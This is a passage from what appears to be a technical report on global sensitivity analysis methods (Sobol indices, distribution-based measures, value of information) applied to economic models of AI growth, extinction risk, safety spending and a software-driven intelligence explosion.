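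The best share of GDP is zero in a third of the draws, so its logarithm is not usable. Analysts sometimes add a small constant before taking logs, but the constant's size then determines how far the zeros lie from the other values, and so how much of the variance they cause.

### Yes-or-no outputs

The variance of a yes-or-no output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. Spending is worthwhile in 66.9% of Jones's draws, so the variance is 0.669 × 0.331 = 0.22. Learning an input's value can change the probability of a yes. The input's first-order index is the variance of this updated probability across the input's possible values, divided by the total variance. For example, spending is worthwhile in about 5% of draws if ξ is 0.05, 76% if it is 0.5 and 92% if it is 0.95 (own calculation).

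The log ratio has no interactions, but interactions account for a third of the variance in whether it is above or below zero. Changing φ can change the sign only if the other inputs put the log ratio close enough to zero for φ to move it across. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) shows the same effect for the sum of three independent, normally distributed inputs. If the output is whether the sum exceeds its mean, the three first-order indices add up to 0.65. If the threshold is high enough that only 1% of draws exceed it, they add up to 0.17, and interactions account for the other 83% of the variance (own calculation).

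Analysing a rare outcome requires total indices. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (Papaioannou and Straub, 2024) notes that as a failure becomes less likely, first-order indices fall and total indices rise. Rare outcomes also require many draws. If an event has a probability of 0.1%, a matrix of 4,096 random draws will contain about four cases of it.

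When the output is whether to spend anything, the total indices are 0.60 for ξ, 0.44 for both φ and p0, 0.14 for V and 0.08 for T (own calculation). V has a first-order index of only 0.01, so research on V would be a poor choice for funding, but its total index is too large for an analyst to hold it constant safely.

A yes-or-no output also ignores the amount, so a best share of 0.1% of GDP counts the same as one of 30%. Il Idrissi and colleagues distinguish between which inputs cause an event, such as a river flooding, and which inputs matter once it has happened, such as those that affect the flood's depth. For safety spending, an analyst could first decompose whether to spend and then decompose the amount among the draws with positive spending. The inputs are no longer independent in those draws, because a low φ usually comes with a high p0 or ξ, without which spending would be zero. Shapley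 effects would therefore be a better choice than Sobol indices for the second step.

### Whether AI research becomes self-accelerating

The published application closest to the growth-risk models has a yes-or-no output. Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with fixed computing power and a fixed number of human researchers, and calls this acceleration a software-driven intelligence explosion.

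AI can speed up AI research in two ways in this model. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output that a unit of computing power supplies on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans eventually hold everything back. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks and adds no research labor. An explosion therefore requires both of these returns to be above 1:

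- Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs.
- Capability returns are the rate at which the share of human-only tasks shrinks, divided by (1 − σ) times the growth rate of research inputs. The elasticity σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another.

Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of cumulative research effort has to produce more than one doubling of efficiency to sustain the next. The same holds for the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research output. Tadepalli uses three inputs to estimate how fast the human-only share shrinks: growth in the time horizon (the length of task that AI completes half the time), the part of that growth that comes from better software, and a "tail index" for how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer.

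| Input | Baseline | Range | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth per year | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 0.45 |
| Research input growth per year | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 0.11 |
| Tail index of task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 0.02 |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Software share of time-horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Time-horizon growth per year | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0.00 |

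At baseline, efficiency returns are 1.07 and capability returns are 3.45, so both conditions hold, though the first only barely does. Tadepalli drew the six inputs independently 200,000 times. Efficiency returns were above 1 in 56% of draws, capability returns in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is the share of draws that produce an explosion, not the probability of one.

Learning the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the variance on average, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The paper reports no total indices, but the total index for efficiency growth is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76, of which 0.31 is interaction with the other inputs. The other five first-order indices add up to 0.16, so the remaining 0.08 of the 0.24 comes from interactions among those five inputs (own calculation).

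Interactions are expected here because an explosion requires two conditions to hold together. Fast efficiency growth makes no difference in a draw where capability growth is too slow. Tadepalli reports that explosions occur in 0% of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. An index of 0.45 means that learning the rate of efficiency growth would typically change the probability of an explosion by about 34 percentage points (own calculation).

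The first-place ranking looks fairly secure, and the assumed range for efficiency growth may even be too narrow. Tadepalli pools four estimates, which run from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, and sets the width of the distribution by averaging the uncertainty within each source, which leaves out the disagreement between sources. With the paper's weights, the four estimates have a standard deviation of 0.93 in logs (own calculation), while the simulation uses 0.40. A wider distribution would probably increase the index.

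The indices do not carry over to a growth-risk model, because they were computed for explosive AI progress and not for welfare or extinction. An explosion could raise both the growth boost and the hazard, which could strengthen or weaken the case for accepting the risk. The explosion model also leaves out a possible bottleneck, since none of its six inputs represents the computing power that experiments need.

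### Outputs with no finite variance

Some natural outputs have no Sobol indices, because the decomposition requires a finite variance. Jones's best run time can be one of them. With logarithmic utility, it is 1/h − v/g, or zero if that is negative. If the yearly hazard h is equally likely to take any value from zero to 2%, some draws will be extremely close to zero and give enormous run times. These are common enough to make both the mean and the variance infinite.

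A simulation would still produce indices, because any finite sample has a finite variance. The table shows the results when the analyst keeps the hazard above a small floor, with 10% growth and a life-year worth 6 years of consumption (own calculation).

| Lowest hazard allowed | Mean run time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 years | 158 years |
| 0.01% | 207 years | 655 years |
| 0.001% | 321 years | 2,203 years |

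The median stays close to 40 years throughout. If growth is uncertain too, the hazard's share of the variance approaches 100% as the floor falls. An analyst could conclude that only the hazard matters, even though the result comes entirely from the lowest values in its range. A variance that keeps jumping upward as the sample grows is one warning sign.

This problem arises only when utility is logarithmic or close to it. With γ fixed at 2, the run time grows only with the logarithm of 1/h, and its variance is finite. But if γ varies continuously over a range that starts at exactly 1, the variance is infinite again, although the mean is finite (own calculation).

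Decomposing the total extinction risk that the planner accepts, 1 − e^(−hR*), avoids the difficulty. Substituting the logarithmic run time gives 1 − e^(−(1 − hv/g)), which rises towards an upper limit of 1 − 1/e, or 63%, as the hazard approaches zero. The total risk rises because a planner with logarithmic utility runs a safer AI for so much longer. With the hazard uniformly distributed from zero to 2%, the accepted risk averages 31%, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points (own calculation).

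The accepted risk can also give a different ranking from the run time when both have finite variances. In the earlier example with hazards of 0.1% and 0.2%, the hazard's share falls from 11% for the run time to less than 0.1% for the accepted risk, and curvature accounts for nearly all of the rest (own calculation). Under logarithmic utility, doubling the hazard roughly halves the run time, so the total risk hardly changes. An analyst who cares about the chance of extinction and one who cares about the length of the AI program would therefore draw opposite conclusions about whether the hazard is worth studying.

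Jones's approximate formula for the spending share has a similar defect, because it subtracts 1/(ξT), which has no finite mean when ξ can be arbitrarily close to zero. Setting negative results to zero makes the variance finite, but the formula can still give a share above 100% of GDP. The exact solution always lies between 0 and 100% of GDP, so its variance is finite whatever the input distributions.

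### Measures that do not use variance

Lo Piano and colleagues note that variance can be a poor summary of outputs that are skewed or have several peaks. The best spending share has a spike at zero and a long right tail, so variance may summarize its uncertainty poorly. Distribution-based measures instead compare the output's whole distribution before and after learning an input's value.

Borgonovo's δ, which dates from 2007, measures the area between the two probability densities:

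δ = ½ × E[∫ |f(y) − f(y|X)| dy]

Here f(y) is the density of the output when all inputs vary, f(y|X) is its density once X is known, and E averages over the values of X. δ is zero if the output is independent of X, and it never exceeds 1. An output with a spike at zero has no density, so the formula does not apply to it. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) extends δ to such cases with the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

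PAWN, which Pianosi and Wagener introduced in 2015, uses cumulative distributions instead. The analyst divides an input's range into perhaps ten intervals and compares the output's cumulative distribution in each interval with its cumulative distribution over the whole sample. The largest vertical gap between the two curves is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The index is the mean, median or maximum of these distances.

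For a yes-or-no output, δ and the mean-based version of PAWN both reduce to the average change in the probability of a yes. Learning ξ changes the probability that safety spending is worthwhile by about 20 percentage points on average, and learning φ or p0 changes it by about 15 (own calculation). Many readers will find those figures easier to interpret than variance shares of 0.29 and 0.18.

These measures also detect inputs that change the spread of the output without changing its mean. In the earlier example of AI that makes either 1 or 9 generations better or worse off, the number of generations had a first-order index of zero. Its δ is 0.5, the same as for the direction of the effect (gain or loss). The mean version of PAWN gives 0.25 for the number of generations and 0.5 for the direction (own calculation), so δ and PAWN can also disagree with each other.

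Extreme values affect these measures much less than they affect variance shares. In the four-cell table of run times, δ is 0.5 for the hazard and 0.25 for curvature. Replacing the 40-year run time with 4,000 years would leave both figures unchanged but would move the variance shares of the hazard, curvature and their interaction from 44%, 28% and 28% to a third each (own calculation). The measures exist even when the variance is infinite, because a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1.

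They also make it unnecessary to choose between an amount and its logarithm. *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) proves that a broad family of such measures, which includes δ, gives the same result after any smooth, reversible transformation of the output. Sobol indices stay the same only after a change of units or the addition of a constant. The first-dollar ratio and its logarithm therefore have the same δ for every input. The yes-or-no version does not, because a yes or no doesn't determine the ratio.

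### What these measures cannot do

*Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) points out that distribution-based indices have no equivalent of Sobol's decomposition, which makes indices for groups of inputs hard to interpret and leaves no natural total to divide by. A δ of 0.5 for one input and 0.25 for another ranks the two inputs but does not give their shares of the uncertainty, and neither value separates an input's own effect from its interactions.

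δ and PAWN cannot detect some interactions. Lo Piano and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two inputs between 0 and 1 and keeps only the part after the decimal point. If one input is known, the output is still equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so δ and PAWN are zero for both inputs. Yet the two inputs together determine the output completely, and each has a total Sobol index of 1.

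PAWN estimates also depend on how the analyst sets up the calculation. In *A sensitivity analysis of the PAWN sensitivity index*, Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli (2019) applied the index to test functions whose important inputs were already known, varying the number of runs, the number of intervals, the random sampling and the summary statistic (mean, median or maximum). In one function, six inputs acted only through interactions. Their PAWN values overlapped by 75% to 95% with those of inputs that had no effect, and by 35% to 90% even with large samples and well-chosen settings. For the total Sobol index, the overlap between influential and uninfluential inputs was at most 5%. The test functions were deliberately difficult, but growth-risk models also have strong interactions.

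A PAWN estimate is never exactly zero in a finite sample, so the analyst needs a threshold for "no effect". *An evaluation of empirical equations for assessing local scour around bridge piers* (2026) sets this threshold by calculating the index for a dummy input from repeated resamples of the full set of outputs. Any real input whose index is no higher than the dummy's has no detectable influence.

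The methods can disagree in practice as well as on test functions. In *Neighbourhood flood damage amplifies mortgage default cascades*, Valle, Kandhai and colleagues (2026) applied both Sobol indices and PAWN to a simulation of Dutch mortgage holders. Both methods found that the most influential input was the weight households give to the condition of their neighborhood. The Sobol analysis ranked the effect of debt pressure second, but PAWN could not distinguish it from an input with no effect. PAWN's weakness with interactions may explain the difference. Total indices in growth-risk models are often two or three times the first-order ones, so it is safer to use δ or PAWN to check a Sobol analysis than to replace it.

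## When a large variance share matters for a decision, and when it does not

A planner deciding whether to adopt a risky AI mainly cares whether learning more about an input could change the decision. An input can cause most of the variance in a model's results even when the same option is best at every value the input might take. Oakley (2009), in *Decision-theoretic sensitivity analysis for complex computer models*, warned that variance-based rankings can therefore be misleading about which inputs matter.

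### The value of learning an input

The usual alternative is the expected value of perfect information about an input, or its information value. It compares a planner who learns the input before choosing with one who has to choose without it:

Information value of X = E[max E(welfare | X)] − max E(welfare)

Each "max" picks the option with the highest expected welfare. The information value is never negative, because a planner can always ignore what they learn. It is also an upper limit on the value of studying the input, since real studies reduce uncertainty without removing it.

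With only two options, information has value only if it can change the choice. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou, 2021) gives the example of strengthening a structure for 1 million to avoid a failure that would cost 100 million. Strengthening pays if the probability of failure is above 1%. The current estimate is 0.74%, so the owner does nothing, and learning an input's value helps only if it raises the estimate above 1%. If the estimate rose to 3%, the owner would strengthen the structure and save an expected 2 million (own calculation).

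Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, proposed the expected value of perfect information as a sensitivity measure for medical decisions. They objected that existing measures reflected how likely a decision was to change but not how much the change was worth. *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (Felli and Hazen, 1999) explains that an input's information value equals the probability that learning the input changes the choice, multiplied by the average gain when it does.

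Felli and Hazen calculated the value of learning inputs exactly in a published comparison of treatments for a throat cancer. Surgery followed by radiation came out best, with 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. The original analysts had used conventional sensitivity analysis and judged the decision sensitive to five inputs. Learning any one of these exactly was worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks, or about nine days. The most valuable single input, the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, was not among the five. Felli and Hazen had to construct the probability distributions from ranges and remarks in the original analysis, so their figures are approximate.

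### An adoption decision

In Jones's cutoff model, an input's variance share can differ greatly from the value of learning that input. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the risk cutoff is 4.9% if mortality stays at 1% a year and 29.0% if AI halves it. Suppose the planner considers the two mortality rates equally likely, and a one-time extinction risk of 1% as likely as one of 10%. Learning the risk means learning which of its two probabilities is correct, not whether extinction will happen.

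The gain from adopting AI, as a fraction of welfare without it, is (1 − p)/(1 − p*) − 1. The table gives all four cases (own calculation).

| | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality stays at 1% | 0.041 | −0.054 | −0.007 |
| Mortality falls to 0.5% | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.332 |
| Average | 0.218 | 0.107 | 0.163 |

Mortality accounts for 90% of the variance, the risk for almost 10%, and their interaction for 0.2%. Without further information the planner adopts, for an average gain of 0.163. The information values are as follows (own calculation):

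- **Risk alone: zero.** The average gain is positive at either risk, so the planner adopts in both cases.
- **Mortality alone: 0.003.** If mortality will not fall, the planner declines and avoids an average loss of 0.007. This happens half the time.
- **Both: 0.013.** The planner declines only in the one bad case and avoids a loss of 0.054 a quarter of the time.

Learning the risk alone is worth nothing, but learning both the risk and mortality is worth four times as much as learning mortality alone. The order of study therefore matters. If research on mortality shows that AI will halve it, the planner can adopt AI without studying the risk further. If the research shows no improvement, learning the risk becomes worth 0.020.

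Unlike a 90% variance share, the value of information can also be expressed in years of consumption, which a funder can compare with the cost of research. In this example, welfare without AI is equivalent to 325 years of today's consumption per person, so learning mortality is worth about 1.1 years of consumption per person and learning both is worth 4.4 years (own calculation).

The input with the larger variance share can even be less valuable to learn. Suppose the planner thinks there is only a 5% chance that AI halves mortality. Mortality still accounts for 70% of the variance, but learning it is worth 0.006, while learning the risk is worth 0.019 (own calculation). Without more information, the planner would still narrowly choose to adopt, but a 10% risk would now reverse the decision.

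In real engineering projects too, an input can have a large variance share without mattering to the decision. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, studied the choice among three Swiss sites for nuclear waste, judged only on the probability that erosion exposes the waste within a million years. The rate at which the rock rises had a large first-order index at every site, but its information value was zero because the same site had the lowest probability of exposure at every rate. The information value of all the uncertain inputs together was also zero, so further research on them would not have changed the choice on this criterion.

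### The case for variance shares

Calculating the value of information requires a list of options and a payoff for each, which published models often lack. Jones's models could inform a government setting a safety budget, a company deciding whether to release a system, or a researcher choosing what to measure, but each would need a separate calculation. All three could use the same Sobol indices as a description of the model, but the indices don't determine which option any of them should choose.

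The MUCM toolkit's *Discussion* of decision-based sensitivity analysis, part of an online guide to complex computer models, calls variance measures a natural choice when there is no explicit decision problem. It adds that information values, unlike variance shares, do not divide into main effects and interactions, even when the inputs are independent. For example, if the options are "adopt" and "decline", there is no average option from which to measure an effect.

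For one kind of decision, the two approaches give the same answer. MUCM toolkit's *Example* page works through the case of someone who has to estimate the output Y and whose loss is the square of the error:

1. The best estimate is the mean of Y, and the expected loss is Var(Y).
2. After learning X, the best estimate is E[Y|X], and the expected loss is the average variance that remains.
3. The reduction in expected loss is Var(E[Y|X]). Dividing by Var(Y) gives the first-order index.

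A forecaster estimating the welfare gain in the adoption example would therefore be right to study mortality first. The same reasoning supports Tadepalli's conclusion, drawn from an index of 0.45, that better measurement of efficiency progress has the highest information value for judging whether an intelligence explosion is plausible. The conclusion is correct for a forecaster whose stated probability is scored by squared error, but a regulator may not need to fund the same measurement, because the regulator's best policy might be the same with or without it.

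Variance shares are a better guide when the decision is how much of something to choose. Straub and Betz's team compared information value with Sobol indices for a hypothetical flood barrier that could be designed to any strength. Learning the barrier's actual strength had 47% of the value of learning everything, and its Sobol index was 30%. The figures were 39% and 26% for the typical flood load, and 6% and 2% for the cost of failure. Both measures rank these three inputs in the same order.

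Jones's spending model gives a similar result. Suppose the danger is ten years away and the planner must commit to one spending share before learning more. Under Jones's distributions for the other four inputs, the best commitment is about 12% of GDP (own calculation). This is well above Jones's 8.1%, which is the average of the shares planners would choose after learning every input. The planner who must commit spends more because spending too little when the risk is high and treatable does more harm than spending too much when the risk is low or untreatable.

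Learning the risk (p0) or the mitigable share (φ) is worth the most to this planner. Learning safety effectiveness (ξ) is worth about 70% as much, and learning the value of remaining life (V) about 20% as much (own calculation). The order of p0, φ and ξ matches their first-order indices for the best spending share, where ξ is also third, but not those for whether to spend anything, where ξ is first. The indices for the spending share are therefore the better guide for someone setting a budget.

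For a variance share to show whether an input matters to a decision, the output analyzed has to be the choice itself, not the resulting welfare. In the basic run-time model, halving the discount rate doubles welfare, so the rate could account for much of the variance in welfare, but its information value is zero because it doesn't affect the best run time.

An input that does not itself affect the choice can still be worth learning about if it is correlated with one that does. In another example from the MUCM toolkit, a planner adjusts a setting to minimize costs that depend on two uncertain inputs, only one of which affects the best setting. Learning the other is worth nothing if the two are independent. If they are correlated, it is worth 0.17, compared with 4.67 for the input that affects the setting directly. Evidence about AI-driven growth could have some indirect value if faster growth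 usually comes with a higher hazard.

### Importance that changes across the input space

A single ranking can also mislead a research program because the important inputs may differ from one part of the input space to another. Kozlova, Helo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Importance*, propose a heterogeneity index, H, to measure how much they differ. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the model runs into regions, using the values of one input, the output, or an outside condition such as "flood" and "no flood". The default for a continuous variable is five regions with equal numbers of runs.
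2. In each region, calculate every input's share of the variance, splitting each two-input interaction equally between the inputs involved.
3. Rescale the shares in each region so that they add up to 1.
4. For each pair of regions, add up the absolute differences between the shares and halve the total. H is the average over all pairs.

H is 0 if the shares are the same in every region and can be at most 1. If one input has 80% of the importance in one region and 20% in another, and a second input has the rest, H is 0.6, meaning that 60% of the importance would have to move from one input to the other to make the two regions' shares match.

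When Jones's twelve risk cutoffs are grouped by curvature (γ), H is 0.62, because growth accounts for 92% of the importance at γ = 1.01 and mortality for more than 99% at γ = 2 or 3. Without the γ = 1.01 row, H falls to 0.005 (own calculation). The overall ranking therefore obscures that the two cases call for different research, on growth when γ = 1.01 and on mortality when γ = 2 or 3.

Kozlova and colleagues tested H on nine mathematical functions and three applied models. In the functions, an input's overall importance was a poor guide to its H. Some inputs with large variance shares had an H near zero, while several inputs of one six-input function had small shares but a fairly high H. Similarly, in a model of fatigue in welded steel, the steel grade had only 10% of the overall importance but an H of 0.24. The grade explained little of the stress, but the importance of the other inputs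 depended considerably on the grade.

The result can depend on how the output is divided into regions. In a model of river flooding, dividing the runs into five equal groups by water depth gave an H of only 0.19. Floods occurred in about 0.03% of runs, so even the deepest group consisted almost entirely of runs without a flood. Comparing flood runs with the rest raised H to 0.64. Flow rate explained most of the variation in depth when there was no flood, but channel roughness became much more important in flood runs. A growth-risk model with rare catastrophes would also need to separate catastrophe runs from the rest.

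H can miss changes that matter, such as a reversal in the direction of an effect. In a model of the carbon footprint of wooden pallets, reusing a pallet more often reduces emissions if it ends up in a landfill but raises them if it is burned, because burned wood replaces fossil fuel in the model. The method of disposal had an H of just 0.03, since variance shares ignore the direction of an effect. H could therefore miss the reversals that discounting causes in Jones's cutoffs. It also leaves out interactions among three or more inputs. Kozlova and colleagues suggest about 10,000 runs for a stable estimate.

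### Inputs that express values

A large variance share suggests a research priority only if research can reduce the uncertainty. That is doubtful for curvature and discounting, which partly express how much a planner cares about inequality, risk or future generations. Two planners could agree on all the data and still choose different values for these parameters. Part of curvature's 68% share of the variance in Jones's cutoffs may therefore reflect disagreement that no study would resolve.

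A common response is to fix the value choices and report results separately for each. Jones does this in the tables of cutoffs, and points out that people with different values of γ will feel very differently about using AI. The heterogeneity index works the same way when the runs are split by an input with a few distinct values. That input is constant within each region, so it has no share of the variance there.

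The table repeats the adoption example for four sets of value choices. As before, r is time preference minus the birth rate. Information values are fractions of welfare without AI (own calculation).

| Value choices | Mortality's share of variance | Learn risk | Learn mortality | Learn both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01, r = 1% | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| γ = 2, r = 1% | 90% | 0 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| γ = 3, r = 1% | 90% | 0 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
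| γ = 2, r = −0.45% | 99% | 0 | 0.016 | 0.020 |

Mortality accounts for at least 90% of the variance in every row. A planner with nearly logarithmic utility gains nothing from learning the inputs, because adoption is best in all four cases. A planner with γ = 3 gets most of the available value from learning mortality alone, while one with γ = 2 and r = 1% gets most of it only by learning both inputs.

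Straub and Betz's team also reported results for a proposed flood basin on the Danube at different discount rates. At 2%, the basin had an expected net benefit of €6.8 million, and learning the indirect damage from floods was worth up to €215,000. At 1%, the net benefit rose to €27.7 million and the information value of every input fell to practically zero, because nothing the planners might learn was likely to make the basin a bad investment. The Sobol indices were the same at both rates. Information was most valuable at about 2.5%, where the basin would just break even.

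Researchers disagree about whether to assign probabilities to value choices. Felli and Hazen take the Bayesian position that probability distributions should describe all uncertainty about a model's inputs. On that view, a planner who is unsure how much weight future people deserve can assign probabilities to different discount rates. This is useful in practice because a government has to adopt one policy, and separate results for each set of values may support different policies.

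One objection to taking a probability-weighted average over value choices is that the result may not represent anyone's values. Averaging also requires a common scale for welfare. With a 1% risk and unchanged mortality, adopting AI raises welfare by 52% if γ is 1.01 and by 4% if γ is 2 (own calculation). Averaging these figures assumes that a 1% gain means the same under both utility functions. A different scale could change both the variance shares and the recommended choice.
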